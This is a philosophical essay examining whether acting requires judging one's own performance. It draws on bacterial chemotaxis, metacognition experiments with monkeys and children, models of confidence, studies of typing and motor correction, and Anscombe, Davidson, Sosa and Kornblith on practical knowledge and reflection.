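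If Winning is right, detection determines what counts as a failure, which would be a strong reason to accept something like the detection premise. But the account has trouble with faulty checks. Suppose that one patrol robot breaks down and starts scrapping sound workers. If the standard is whatever the patrols enforce, those workers are malfunctioning and the broken robot has made no mistake. To say that it has made a mistake, we need a standard that its own checks don't enforce. Type 1 diabetes is a real case of this problem. Immune cells destroy healthy cells that make insulin, and doctors call this a fault in the immune system, not in the pancreas. Winning could point out that the body has further checks, which remove many dangerous immune cells before they do harm. But those checks failed in the diabetic patient, and the immune cells' attack is still a fault even though nothing caught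 it.

Whole organs are another difficulty. Winning concedes that no single mechanism checks whether a heart is working, and proposes that many small checks add up to one large one, just as a detector for a 1 and a detector for a 5 beside it together detect the sequence (1, 5). He also admits that nobody can yet describe in detail how this works in a heart. A heart whose cells are individually healthy but contract out of step pumps hardly any blood, and it isn't obvious which combination of molecular checks would detect that.

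Even if these problems have solutions, the account gives little support to step 4. A cell that removes a badly folded protein is evaluating one of its parts, not its own performance. Many such checks may take place in a driver's liver, but they don't assess her driving. Winning himself denies that controllers have to check themselves. On his account, a controller has a standard linking its inputs to its outputs. It would need further capacities to have a standard for whether it is controlling effectively or malfunctioning, and he doesn't require controllers to have them.

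Winning also follows Haugeland in allowing that a community may enforce a norm that benefits nobody. Self-maintenance, by contrast, gives the organism something to lose but doesn't guarantee that anything detects the loss. Defending the full argument would require combining Winning's norms with self-maintenance, so that the checks track what keeps the organism alive. Bacteria look like a good place to find this combination.

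### A bacterium in a gradient

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims in roughly straight runs of about a second. Between runs it tumbles briefly, which points it in a new, more or less random direction. In a gradient of an attractive chemical such as the amino acid aspartate, it tumbles less often when the concentration is rising, so its runs up the gradient are longer. Suppose a cell swims in a narrow channel at 20 micrometres a second, and each tumble is equally likely to send it either way. If its upward runs last two seconds and its downward runs one, a run in each direction takes it 40 micrometres up and 20 back. On average, it gains 20 micrometres every three seconds without choosing a direction.

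The cell compares the current concentration of attractant with the concentration a few seconds ago, because it is too small to get much information by comparing its front with its back. Receptors on its surface bind the attractant, which quickly reduces an internal signal that promotes tumbling. A slower reaction then chemically modifies the receptors until the signal returns to its usual level. Because the modifications lag a few seconds behind the binding, the signal depends on how the concentration has changed. If the concentration stays constant, the cell soon tumbles about as often in a rich medium as in a poor one.

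Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland demonstrated the comparison over time in 1972, using *Salmonella*, a close relative. They rapidly mixed the bacteria into a solution with more attractant, evenly spread, so there was no gradient to climb. For a while the cells swam with hardly any tumbles, as they would have if they had been making excellent progress.

A little calculus shows why the cells could not tell the difference. If c is the concentration at the cell, v is its speed and g is the slope of the gradient along its path, then

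dc/dt = ∂c/∂t + vg

The left side is the rate of change that the cell encounters. On the right, ∂c/∂t is the change that would have happened at that spot anyway, and vg is the change due to the cell's own swimming. Suppose the concentration increases by one unit every 100 micrometres. A cell swimming straight up the gradient at 20 micrometres a second encounters a rise of 0.2 units a second. It would encounter the same rise if it stayed in place while an experimenter increased the concentration by 0.2 units a second. If the concentration were instead falling at that rate, a cell swimming straight up the gradient would encounter no change, even though it was swimming in the best direction. The receptors respond to the sum of the two terms, and the cell has no separate measure of either.

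In still water, concentrations often change slowly over a few seconds, so most of the change a swimming cell encounters is due to its own movement. The signal is then decent evidence of progress, and natural selection may well have favoured the mechanism for that reason. But the cell doesn't use the signal to assess its swimming as distinct from its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues say in a note that, for *E. coli*, the environment is a succession of changing intensities, and the bacterium has no access to its own displacement in space. They still count a bacterium that swims up a gradient as an agent. Burge doesn't, but his reason is unrelated to self-assessment. He excludes *E. coli* because it cannot steer and can only change how often it tumbles.

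A bacterium can also swim towards more attractant without doing well. In the 1960s Julius Adler found that *E. coli* mutants unable to metabolise the sugar galactose still swam towards it. Such a cell could reach the highest concentration of galactose in the dish and starve there. Barandiaran and colleagues deliberately choose as their model agent a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. They add that a subsystem following a fixed norm regardless of the agent's state acts on the agent as an external constraint. By that test, the mutant's pursuit of galactose is not fully its own action.

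*E. coli* does have a receptor that comes closer to what Di Paolo described. It responds to changes in the cell's own respiration, which directly affects its survival. If any bacterium satisfies the detection premise, this one does, because it detects that its condition is getting worse. But step 4 requires the agent to detect its own failures, and a drop in respiration can mean either that the cell has swum the wrong way or that the oxygen around it is running out. The cell responds to both by tumbling more often.

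## Confidence and the detection of one's own errors

Someone trying to remember an actor's name can judge her own progress better than a bacterium can. She may feel that the name is on the tip of her tongue and keep trying, or feel that she never knew it and give up. These feelings about her search are a fairly reliable guide to whether it will succeed. Psychologists call the monitoring and control of one's own mental processes metacognition. Many define it as thinking about thinking, which would limit it to creatures that have a concept of thought.

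### Judging a memory without the concept of memory

The philosopher Joëlle Proust thinks this definition assumes an answer to a question that research should settle. In *The Philosophy of Metacognition* (2014), she defines metacognition as the capacities by which one cognitive subsystem evaluates *or* represents another in a context-sensitive way. Because of the "or", her definition includes a creature that evaluates its memory without having any thoughts about memory. Her opponents hold that judging one's own mind is a special case of mindreading, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to oneself or others.

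Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, uses findings by the psychologist Asher Koriat to explain how a mind can evaluate a search that it does not represent as a search. When people judge whether they will remember something, they rely mostly on side effects of the attempt, such as how many candidate answers come up and how long the first one takes to arrive. These cues are unrelated to what the answer means. On Proust's account, unconscious processes turn the cues into a conscious feeling of knowing or of uncertainty, which influences whether the person keeps searching. Past results train the mechanism, which compares the present level of confidence with a running average from earlier attempts. The difference is an error signal like the gripper's, except that it measures the agent's own processing.

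Proust distinguishes procedural metacognition, which relies on feelings caused by how easily the mind processes a task, from conceptual metacognition, which uses beliefs about oneself and the task, as when someone expects to forget a name because she has always been bad with names. Paulus, Proust and Sodian tested whether the two can differ in children of about three and a half. The children learned which object went with which animal, and then had to pick the right object out of four. When asked how sure they were, on a scale of five smileys, they reported no more confidence for pairs they remembered than for pairs they had forgotten. But they looked longer at the confident smileys when they had answered correctly. One could object that an easy memory just puts a child in a better mood, which draws her eyes to the happier faces. Proust could accept most of that, since she thinks people judge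 their own performance through a feeling caused by easy processing.

In a review of Proust's book, the philosopher Kourken Michaelian suggests that procedural and conceptual metacognition differ so deeply that they may not belong in one category. Someone could therefore accept everything Proust says about feelings and still refuse to call them metacognition.

### Declining a test

Animals cannot say how sure they are, so experimenters give them a way to avoid questions they would probably get wrong. In Hampton's (2001) memory test, reported in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, a monkey saw a picture, waited, and then had to pick out the same picture from a set. On some trials it could decline the test and take a less attractive food instead. According to the summary in *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, the monkeys matched pictures less accurately after longer delays and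 declined tests at long delays, but they still performed well after them when they were free to decline.

That last result is the important one because declining tests improves a monkey's accuracy only if it tends to decline those for which it has forgotten the picture. Suppose that after a long delay a monkey remembers half the pictures and guesses among four for the rest. If it has to take every test, it will get 62.5% right. If it declines tests at random, or only because the delay was long, it will still get 62.5% of the remaining tests right. So the monkeys' choices must have depended on something that varied between trials with the same delay, most likely the strength of the memory. In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, Templer and Hampton (2011) later tested whether the ability generalises to new versions of the task, and concluded that it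 does.

Kornell, Son and Terrace had monkeys bet on answers they had already given. After picking a picture, a monkey touched one of two icons. The high-confidence icon gave a large reward for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, while the low-confidence icon gave a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the high-confidence icon more often after correct answers than after errors.

Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, argue that animals' "uncertainty" responses are ordinary judgements about the world. They accept that monkeys make flexible decisions, and they do not attribute the responses to simple conditioning. They argue that one process can control another without being *about* it. Attention controls perception, for example, but nobody counts attention as metacognition. In many of the experiments, a monkey has to judge, say, which of two lines is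 longer, and errors are punished with a dull wait before the next trial. On their account, a monkey facing a hard comparison imagines pressing each answer, anticipates the wait and dislikes the prospect. Declining the trial seems better, so it declines. It does not need to think that it is uncertain. People who do the same tasks say that they declined because they felt unsure, but people are often wrong about what caused their choices.

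Capuchin monkeys made poor use of the option to skip a question when there were two possible answers and a guess was right half the time. When Beran and colleagues raised the number of answers to six, a guess was right less than a fifth of the time, and the capuchins began to skip questions sensibly. Carruthers and Ritchie had already suggested that capuchins might just be less sensitive to risk, and the result fits that suggestion. But it would also fit an animal that monitors its own uncertainty, since such an animal should act on its doubts more readily when a guess is more likely to be wrong.

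Nicholson and colleagues gave autistic and non-autistic adults a task like the monkeys' and also asked them to state their confidence in their answers. Performance on one task was almost unrelated to performance on the other. The autistic adults did as well as the others on the monkey task but were worse at stating their confidence, and only the ability to state confidence correlated with mindreading. Carruthers and Williams conclude that only stated confidence is metacognitive. But Proust predicts the same gap, and she takes the gap in young children as evidence for *two* kinds of metacognition. Carruthers and Williams concede that the data are compatible with two kinds, though they see little reason to believe that both exist. The result does count against the idea that the monkeys' ability is an early stage of human self-knowledge.

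Proust grants that competition between stronger and weaker beliefs about the world could explain the early animal experiments, but she thinks more sophisticated ones rule out that explanation. Hampton (2019) goes further and holds that some monkey metacognition depends on introspection of private mental states.

Much of this dispute doesn't affect whether the monkeys assess their own performance. Even on the risk account, a monkey estimates how its own answer will turn out and acts on that estimate. This is confidence in the relevant sense, even if the monkey has no idea that it has a mind. But the experiments don't show that the estimate is separate from the answer. A monkey could use the same sense of familiarity for both, choosing the picture that seems most familiar and declining when even that one seems only slightly familiar.

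### One signal or two

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, worked out what difference a separate signal would make. They call their simplest model "first-order", by which they mean that one internal state produces both the choice and the confidence. (Carruthers uses the same term for thoughts about the world, as opposed to thoughts about thoughts.) Suppose that dots on a screen drift left or right, equally often. The viewer's internal state X is a number that averages +1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward motion, with random noise of variance σ². She answers "right" if X is above zero and "left" otherwise. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that her answer is correct:

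confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|X|/σ²))

If σ is 1, a state of 0.05 gives a confidence of about 52%, and a state of 1 gives about 88%. So a single state can support graded confidence, and she could use it to decline the hard cases, as the monkeys did. But her confidence can never fall below 50%, because if X had favoured the other direction, she would have given the other answer. This means she can never conclude that she has probably just made a mistake, however unsure she is.

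Proust noticed a similar problem for mindreading theories of self-evaluation. As Tobias Störzinger recalls in a discussion on The Brains Blog's *Metacognition* (2016), she argued that knowing that you believe something is different from evaluating the belief. You can compare someone else's belief with the world as you see it, but if you judge your own belief that way, you only repeat your first judgment.

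In Fleming and Daw's second-order model, an agent's choice depends on one internal state and its confidence on another. The two states are correlated but not identical. The system that estimates confidence has access to the action the agent took, but has to infer the state that led to it, just as it would when judging another person.

Suppose that half of the stacking robot's boxes hold tins and half hold glasses, and that the tins have to go at the bottom. A camera identifies the contents from a worn label. It is right 80% of the time but doesn't indicate which labels are harder to read. If the robot has only the camera, its confidence is 0.8 for every box, so it can never judge that it has misidentified one.

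Suppose the robot also has a weight sensor in its gripper, which is right 90% of the time and whose errors are independent of the camera's. Out of 100 boxes, the camera gets 80 right. The sensor wrongly disagrees on 8 of those and correctly disagrees on 18 of the other 20. The robot's camera-based choice is therefore right in only 8 of the 26 disagreements, or about 31%, compared with 72 of the 74 agreements, or about 97%. If the robot reverses its choice at every disagreement, it spoils 8 correct choices and fixes 18 wrong ones, which raises its accuracy from 80% to 90%.

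The improvement depends on the second signal being independent. Suppose the sensor fails on half the boxes, and its software fills the gap by repeating the camera's answer. The two then disagree on 13 boxes, and reversing the camera's answer on all of them raises accuracy only to 85%. If the sensor always repeats the camera, the two never disagree and accuracy doesn't improve. Copying can also make the robot overconfident. When the sensor copies on half the boxes, the two agree on 87 and are right about 76 of those, so the robot should be about 87% sure when they agree. If it treats the signals as independent, it will be 97% sure. Fleming and Daw likewise found that mistaken beliefs about the noise in the two states, or the correlation between them, produce systematic over- or underconfidence.

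A second signal can also be useful when it is less accurate than the first. If the sensor is right only 70% of the time, it disagrees with the camera on 38 boxes, and the camera is right on about 63% of those. The robot should therefore not reverse its choices, but it could hand those 38 boxes to a person and be right on about 90% of the rest. The sensor would then help it recognise doubtful choices without ever showing that a choice was probably wrong.

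The robot's weight sensor is better than its camera, but it has to choose a box by camera because it can weigh one only by lifting it. If it had both readings in advance, it should use both to choose, and it would then have no new evidence for catching its mistakes. Fleming and Daw also describe an intermediate model of this kind, in which the agent keeps all the evidence behind its choice and adds whatever arrives later. This is enough to detect errors. A fully second-order system is needed when the evaluating part has lost some of the original evidence or never had it.

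In that situation the agent's own action becomes evidence. The good sensor alone would make the robot 90% sure that a box holds tins. If it then learns that the camera's choice was also tins, it can be 97% sure, even though it has not seen the label. Fleming and Daw therefore predict that people will distinguish their correct answers from their errors better after answering than before. They cite as support a study by Siedlecka and colleagues, in which people judged whether a word solved an anagram. Those who rated their confidence after deciding gave ratings that followed accuracy more closely than those who rated it before. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports a similar improvement in two experiments, although the predicted drop in overall confidence appeared only in the second. People who answer first also have more time to think before they rate themselves,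 so experiments on timing alone can't fully isolate the effect of the action.

Interventions on the brain are more direct evidence that performance and self-assessment are separable. In an earlier experiment, Fleming and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. Pulses that conflicted with the person's response lowered confidence in correct answers, and pulses that matched it raised confidence, while accuracy stayed the same. When Komura and colleagues silenced neurons in the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain, their monkey declined more trials but did no worse at the task. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can also tell visual stimuli apart well above chance while having little idea whether they got any particular one right. So at least some kinds of performance can continue when self-assessment is weak or distorted.

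### Repairing a mistake

*Metacognition, Agency, and Errors*, a post on the same blog, describes a proposal that its author was developing with Santiago Amaya. On this proposal, an agent must be able to recognise its own mistakes, but it doesn't need beliefs about its beliefs. They collect cases in which animals correct mistakes that nobody has pointed out to them. An orangutan called Siti, for example, was about to bite into a rattan stem four leaves down, when the right place was three. She paused with her mouth open, looked at the tip, moved up one leaf and bit there.

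Siti may only have taken a second look at the stem, but that would still be a way of catching an error, since the second look supplied new evidence. It is harder to show from such cases that all agents must be able to catch their errors. Even if repairing a mistake shows that an animal is an agent, an animal that never repairs one may still be an agent. The robot with only a camera places four boxes out of five correctly and cannot discover its errors. Anyone who denies that it acts needs a further argument, beyond the fact that some animals repair their mistakes.

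The post also mentions an experiment in which Hampton and Hampstead found that a monkey that hit the screen hard was right only about half the time, while one that touched it gently was mostly right. An onlooker could use the force of the touch to estimate the monkey's accuracy. The finding does not show that the monkey did so, because an agent's movements can contain information about its reliability that the agent doesn't use.

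Skilled typists' reports of their own errors can conflict with how their fingers respond. Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump (2010) secretly changed what typists saw on the screen, sometimes correcting a real mistake before it appeared and sometimes inserting a mistake into a correctly typed word. According to *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing*, typists accepted blame for the inserted errors and did not report the corrected ones. Yet they slowed down after real errors, as typists usually do, but not after inserted ones.

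Logan and Crump explain this with two feedback loops. An inner loop controls the keystrokes, and an outer loop handles words and relies on the screen. Slowing is only indirect evidence that the inner loop evaluates keystrokes, since a misplaced finger might need time to recover. Surprise can't explain the slowing, because an error that appears on the screen after a correct keystroke should be at least as surprising. Trusting the screen is reasonable outside the laboratory, where it almost always shows what the typist typed.

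Pinet and Nozari (2022), in *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, collected nearly 15,000 errors from 145 people who typed single words from dictation, and asked whether the typists were aware of their repairs. After testing other explanations, they concluded that people sometimes repair an error without being aware of it, so unreported checking can correct errors as well as slow typing. The unconscious repairs were sensitive to whether the final result was right, and their timing differed from that of conscious repairs only during the repair itself.

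A typist's reports can therefore disagree with her typing, and even with her corrections. When the computer corrected a mistake, the typist's fingers slowed as they would after an error, but she reported that she had made none. This slowing and the corrections typists make without noticing suggest that the part that acts still does some checking, so the experiments don't show that skilled typing needs no self-assessment. They do count against the idea that an agent makes a single judgment of its own performance.

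### Corrections that people do not notice

Arm movements show a similar split. Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects*, asked people to draw lines straight ahead on a tablet while a mirror hid the hand and showed a line from a computer screen. On some trials the computer turned the line left or right by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees. The subjects compensated by moving the hand the other way, so that the line they saw went straight. On a 20-centimetre line, a 10-degree correction would put the hand about 3.5 centimetres to one side.

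After each trial the experimenters asked which way the hand had gone. The subjects greatly underestimated how far it had strayed. Nine misjudged even the direction, while four got it right. In a second session, they drew the direction with their eyes closed instead of describing it, and did poorly again. That makes it unlikely that they knew where their hands had gone but couldn't put it into words.

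People do notice larger disturbances. *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation* describes a tracking task in which people could not distinguish a rotation of 20 degrees from no rotation, although it increased their errors and changed their movements. They did notice a rotation of 60 degrees. When the experimenters removed the rotation halfway through a movement, only the larger one had an after-effect. Awareness may therefore depend on the size of the mismatch, with the motor system correcting small mismatches without the person noticing.

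These experiments are good evidence that a person can correct a movement without knowing it, but weaker evidence that she cannot judge how well she is doing. Fourneret and Jeannerod asked their subjects where the hand had gone, but the task was to produce a line that looked straight. A subject who thought she had done so was right, even if her hand was several degrees off to the side.

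## Knowing what one is doing and whether to try

Fourneret and Jeannerod's subjects were wrong about where their hands had gone, but if asked at the time what they were doing, they could have said straight away that they were drawing a line. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe held that anyone who acts intentionally knows what she is doing, and that this knowledge is part of what makes the action intentional. Even if she was right, it would take a further argument to show that every intentional agent can also judge her own performance.

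### The question "Why?"

For Anscombe, an action is intentional if the question "Why?", in the sense that asks for the agent's reason, applies to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action retells her example of a man moving his arms up and down. He is moving them to operate a pump, operating the pump to pump water, and pumping the water, which is poisoned, to kill the people in the house. He is doing all of these things intentionally. But if, when asked why he is pumping water, he honestly replies that he didn't know he was, then he isn't pumping it intentionally, although he may be doing something else intentionally, such as exercising his arms.

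Anscombe held that an agent knows what she is doing without observing it or inferring it from evidence. Other people have to look to find out what someone is writing on a blackboard, but the writer knows even with her eyes shut.

This knowledge is also unusual because, when it doesn't match what the agent does, "the mistake is in the performance", as Anscombe puts it. She imagines a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the detective's record is wrong. But if the man's own list says "butter", he has made a mistake in his shopping, and he can't correct it by changing the list. An agent's knowledge of what she is doing resembles the shopping list.

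The example of the man at the pump shows at most that an intentional agent cannot be completely unaware of what she is doing. It doesn't prove that she must have *knowledge* of it, because the man who had no idea that he was pumping water was completely unaware of it. Asking a man why he is pumping water also tells him that he is, so his reply doesn't show whether he already knew.

Some of Anscombe's followers have a better argument. A person can be writing a letter even while she is making a snack in the kitchen. This is true because she intends to write the letter, and that intention will bring her back to the desk. So when she thinks of herself as writing a letter, she is right, and not by accident. Little more is needed to conclude that she knows it.

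### Ten carbon copies

In Donald Davidson's counterexample, a man tries to make ten legible copies at once by putting carbon paper between sheets and pressing as hard as he can on the top one. He doubts that the pressure is reaching the bottom sheets. If ten legible copies come out, Davidson says, the man certainly made them intentionally, even though he neither knew nor confidently believed that he was succeeding. According to Ozaltun, Davidson was so influential that for a while philosophers gave up trying to understand intentional action through the agent's knowledge.

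Michael Thompson replied that an ordinary copier would look at the sheets, find perhaps five good ones and make five more. The copier knows all along that he is making ten copies, because a person can be doing something, such as crossing a road, even if they never finish it. He is unsure only whether one round of pressing will be enough. This reply seems to make the copier's knowledge depend on his ability to check his work and continue, so he still needs some self-assessment.

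Davidson's example therefore works only if the copier has a single chance. Thompson compares him to someone who buys a lottery ticket, and Will Small compares him to an untrained runner attempting a four-minute mile. Success in any of these cases would be luck, and achieving something by luck is not doing it intentionally.

Shepherd and Carter (2022), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, answer with a case in which luck plays a smaller part. In 2003 the baseball player Albert Pujols had a batting average of .359, getting a hit in about 36% of his official turns at bat, while the average player got one in about 26%. His practice and control explain why he did better than average, so Shepherd and Carter think he got many of those hits intentionally. But he failed nearly two times in three, so he could hardly *know*, as he swung, that he was getting a hit. They conclude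 that intentional action is compatible with much more failure in similar circumstances than knowledge is.

One could reply that Pujols intentionally swings at the ball and only hopes that the fielders won't reach it. That is harder to say of another of their examples, a woman who often fails when she tries to crack eggs without spilling any on the counter, because her success doesn't depend on what other people do.

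Davidson proposed a weaker requirement, that an agent must know what she is doing under at least one description. The copier knows that he is writing and Pujols knows that he is swinging, so neither example refutes the requirement. But it doesn't require either man to know whether he is achieving what he set out to do, which is what someone assessing his performance would ask.

Juan Piñeros Glasscock offers another counterexample, in which Sisyphus washes a floor with water that gets dirtier as he goes. At first he is cleaning the floor, but by the end he is only moving dirty water around. Suppose that he can't tell one moment from the next, and that nobody knows something if he could easily have been wrong about it. If Sisyphus knows at one moment that he is intentionally cleaning, he must still be doing so at the next, or he could easily have been wrong. If intentional cleaning always came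 with knowledge, he would know it at the next moment too, and by the same reasoning he would still know it at the end, when he is no longer cleaning. So at some point he must be cleaning intentionally without knowing that he is. Defenders of Anscombe can avoid this conclusion by denying that an agent's knowledge has to be so secure, but then it is less clear why it counts as knowledge.

### What one is doing and how well

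Sisyphus counts as cleaning only while his mopping works, so he can't know that he is cleaning without knowing something about how well the mopping is going. With most actions, though, people can know what they are doing without knowing how well they are doing it. A pianist knows without listening that she is playing a particular sonata, but she has to listen to find out whether her left hand is drowning out the melody. The shopper knows what he is out to buy, but he can still carry margarine home by mistake if he doesn't look in the basket. His list is a standard for his shopping, but to evaluate the shopping he has to compare what he bought with the list, and nothing in Anscombe's account guarantees that he will.

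*Knowing What I Have Done* connects the two more closely, by arguing that knowing what one is doing must include knowing what one has done so far. If so, the shopper also knows that he has bought the bread and still needs butter. Knowing his progress in this way is a modest kind of self-assessment. But if he picked up margarine by mistake, he would presumably think he had got the butter.

Philosophers who accept that agents know what they are doing disagree about what justifies agents' beliefs about their actions. Sarah Paul thinks agents infer what they are doing from what they intend, since people usually do what they intend. Lucy O'Brien and Yannig Luthra think agents need no evidence for these beliefs, because acting on reasons would be impossible without them. Lam (2023), in *Dialectic Delicacies in Arguing for Agential Knowledge*, concentrates on Luthra's version. Luthra argues that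 a norm applies to a person only if she could be warranted in believing that she is complying with it. For example, a rule that her heart must beat eighty times a minute cannot apply to her if she cannot tell whether it does. Since the norms of practical reasoning do apply to us, and we can comply with them only by acting intentionally, Luthra concludes that we must have warrant for our beliefs about our intentional actions.

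Luthra's premise is close to the detection premise in the argument from failure, but Lam raises a dilemma for the way he uses it. If Luthra is trying to *prove* that agents know their actions without observation, he fails, since his conclusion doesn't exclude observation. A runner with a heart monitor could follow the heartbeat rule by looking at the screen. If he is trying to *explain* the knowledge, he seems to reverse the order of explanation. A lifeguard's duty to rescue swimmers presupposes that she can swim, but it doesn't explain why she can. Likewise, norms of reasoning can apply to agents only if they already have access to their own actions, so the norms can't explain that access. Lam allows that someone might show how a norm can explain an ability, though he knows of no other case where one does.

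Lam does not deny that intentional agents know what they are doing, and he calls this knowledge a precondition of rational agency. But Luthra's argument would apply only to agents who are subject to norms of practical reasoning, so it would give no reason to think that a spider needs such knowledge to walk.

### The archer's three kinds of success

In *Knowing full well*, Ernest Sosa (2008) connects performance with self-assessment differently, treating belief as a performance that can succeed at several levels, as an archer's shot can. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, and adroit if it shows the archer's skill. An adroit shot can still be accurate by luck, as when one gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another blows it back into the bullseye. To be apt, the shot must hit the target *because* of the archer's skill.

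An apt shot can still be a bad choice. In Marshall's interview *The Virtue Epistemologist*, Sosa describes a hunter, Diana, who takes a long shot in the dark while drunk. Even if she hits the animal through sheer dexterity, he says, her shot is inferior in one respect, because she chose it poorly given the risk. Sosa therefore adds a higher level of success, the fully apt shot. In a passage quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Knowing Full Well*, he says the aptness of such a performance must derive sufficiently from the agent's assessment of her chances.

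This makes self-assessment part of full success by definition, and requires the attempt to derive from a correct judgement of one's chances. Suppose Diana correctly judges a deer to be within her range but shoots only because a friend has dared her to, and would have shot at any distance. Her shot isn't fully apt, because it doesn't derive from her judgement.

Assessing her chances can also help a hunter even if it doesn't improve her shooting. Suppose that Diana sees ten deer in a season, five close enough that she hits 80% of the time and five far enough away that she hits 20% of the time. She can expect five hits and five misses if she shoots at all ten, and four hits and one miss if she shoots only at the near ones. If a hit earns three points and a miss loses one, because it scares off the herd, she can expect to score 10 by always shooting and 11 by being selective. If there were no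 penalty for missing, she should shoot every time, and knowing her own range would not help her decide.

The choice of shots matters less in some kinds of archery than in others. In *The Routledge Handbook of Virtue Epistemology*, Sosa observes that judging the risk of failure has little effect on a competitive archer's performance, since she has so little choice over which shots to take. Someone can therefore be an excellent competitive archer but a poor judge of when to shoot.

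### Agency or excellence

Diana's drunken shot is the best evidence that Sosa's requirement is a condition for acting excellently, not for acting at all. She draws the bow, aims and hits the animal through her own skill. Sosa calls the result inferior, but he doesn't deny that she shot it. If an agent had to assess her chances before she could act, a reckless shot would be impossible.

David Velleman argued that if an agent doesn't identify with the motives that move her, the standard theory of action leaves her out of her own action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, Mele answered that such an agent does take part in the action, but defectively. The same can be said of Diana, who took part in her shot but judged it badly.

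Trying to do something may require not *believing* that one is bound to fail, but this doesn't require assessing one's chances. Sosa mentions a shot aimed at the moon, and a sober archer who knows that the moon is out of range perhaps can't intend to hit it. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can intend the impossible, and Shepherd and Carter think that people sometimes can. Even if no one can, a creature that never considers its chances still meets the requirement, because it doesn't believe that it is bound to fail.

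Sosa's account of excellence is also disputed. In his later work, as quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Epistemic Explanations*, he says the fully apt archer aims at aptness as well as accuracy. *Aiming at Aptness* (2019) objects that for believers such an aim is overly self-directed and closer to vice than to virtue. A surgeon, for example, should just want her patient to recover, without caring whether he recovers through *her* skill. But she can ask whether an operation is beyond her without caring about the credit, and a good surgeon does ask. The objection therefore counts against aiming at aptness more than against judging one's chances.

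### Kornblith's doubts about reflection

Sosa developed the archery comparison mainly to explain knowledge. He uses the term animal knowledge for apt belief, which is belief that is true because the believer is competent. Reflective knowledge adds a perspective on the belief, including how it came about and how it fits with the person's other beliefs. Someone who withholds judgement on a hard question is like a hunter who chooses not to shoot at a distant deer.

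Kornblith (2009), in *Sosa in perspective*, argued that Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge does not have the importance Sosa gives it, and he extended the criticism in *On Reflection* (2012). He thinks that reflecting on a belief is a psychological process as fallible as any other. Reflection would presumably have special standing only if it made our beliefs more reliable, and he thinks the evidence is against this. Requiring every belief to pass such a check would also lead to a regress, because the belief that it had passed would itself need to be checked.

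Kornblith also doubts that reflection produces a second *kind* of knowledge. Perrine explains in *Against Kornblith Against Reflective Knowledge* that Kornblith compares reflective knowledge with "consultative" knowledge, which a person has after asking her friends what they think. Asking them may be sensible, but nobody thinks it gives her a different kind of knowledge.

Kornblith's evidence comes from psychological research on how badly people identify the causes of their own beliefs. In one such study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right. None of them mentioned its position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered. Kornblith thinks that introspection often works this way. In a passage quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical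 Reviews review of his *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise*, he says that when we ask ourselves why we believe something, we "unknowingly engage in a process of confabulation". We come up with plausible reasons and take them for the real ones. A person who reflects in this way may become more confident in a mistake without becoming more likely to notice it.

Perrine defends Sosa by accepting most of this evidence but denying that it matters much. A driver who knows nothing about engines can still notice that her car sounds odd and take it to a mechanic. Similarly, a reader who cannot trace the causes of her beliefs can notice that her two newspapers contradict each other, remember which has been right more often, and believe that one. Perrine thinks that when Sosa requires people to understand how their beliefs come about, he means this kind of knowledge about sources, such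 as how far to trust something they saw in the rain or heard from a politician. Perrine also answers the comparison with consulting friends by arguing that reflection uses its own general skill, which a person can apply to memory as well as to sight.

Perrine also rejects the assumption that reflection has special value only if it increases reliability. Reflection can help people see how their beliefs fit together and explain them to others. Kornblith agrees that it sometimes has these benefits, but says they come from the other things the person knows and don't make the particular belief any better. Sosa's example of Diana, an archer, suggests an answer. Judging the distance makes her particular shot a better choice, even though it doesn't steady her arm. How much this helps depends on how well she judges her range. If her judgement were no better than chance, consulting it would improve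 neither her choices nor her score for the season.

A fallible check can still catch errors if its mistakes are independent of them, as with the stacking robot's weight sensor. Reflection that only finds reasons for what a person already believes is more like a sensor that duplicates the camera's reading. In the newspaper case, the reader has a second source and a record of past mistakes. A hunter can similarly correct her sense of her range, because she sees where her arrows land. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had no such correction, because nothing that happened to the stockings afterwards would have shown them why they had picked the pair on the right.

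## Standards that belong to action itself

Kornblith asked whether reflection makes people's beliefs more reliable. But the most ambitious version of the constitutive reading, held by some moral philosophers, is that acting, at least for creatures like us, consists partly in holding oneself to a standard. On this view, someone who never did this would move around and have effects but would not act. Reflection could be part of acting in this way even if it were unreliable, since a person can apply a standard badly and still apply it.

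### A house that leaks

Christine Korsgaard calls a standard constitutive when it comes with being a particular kind of thing, and she uses a house as her example. Houses are for shelter, so a house that lets in the rain is a bad house, whatever anyone's taste in houses. Calling a house ugly, by contrast, applies a standard from elsewhere. A pile of bricks with no walls or roof isn't even a bad house, but above that minimum houses can be better or worse. Theories of action must likewise allow for better and worse actions, because otherwise anyone who fell short of the standard would not be acting at all, and nobody could act badly.

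Constitutivism is the view that action has a standard of this kind and that at least some of what we ought to do follows from it. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, divides it into the claim that the norms of rationality and morality follow from the constitutive features of agency and the claim that we cannot help being agents.

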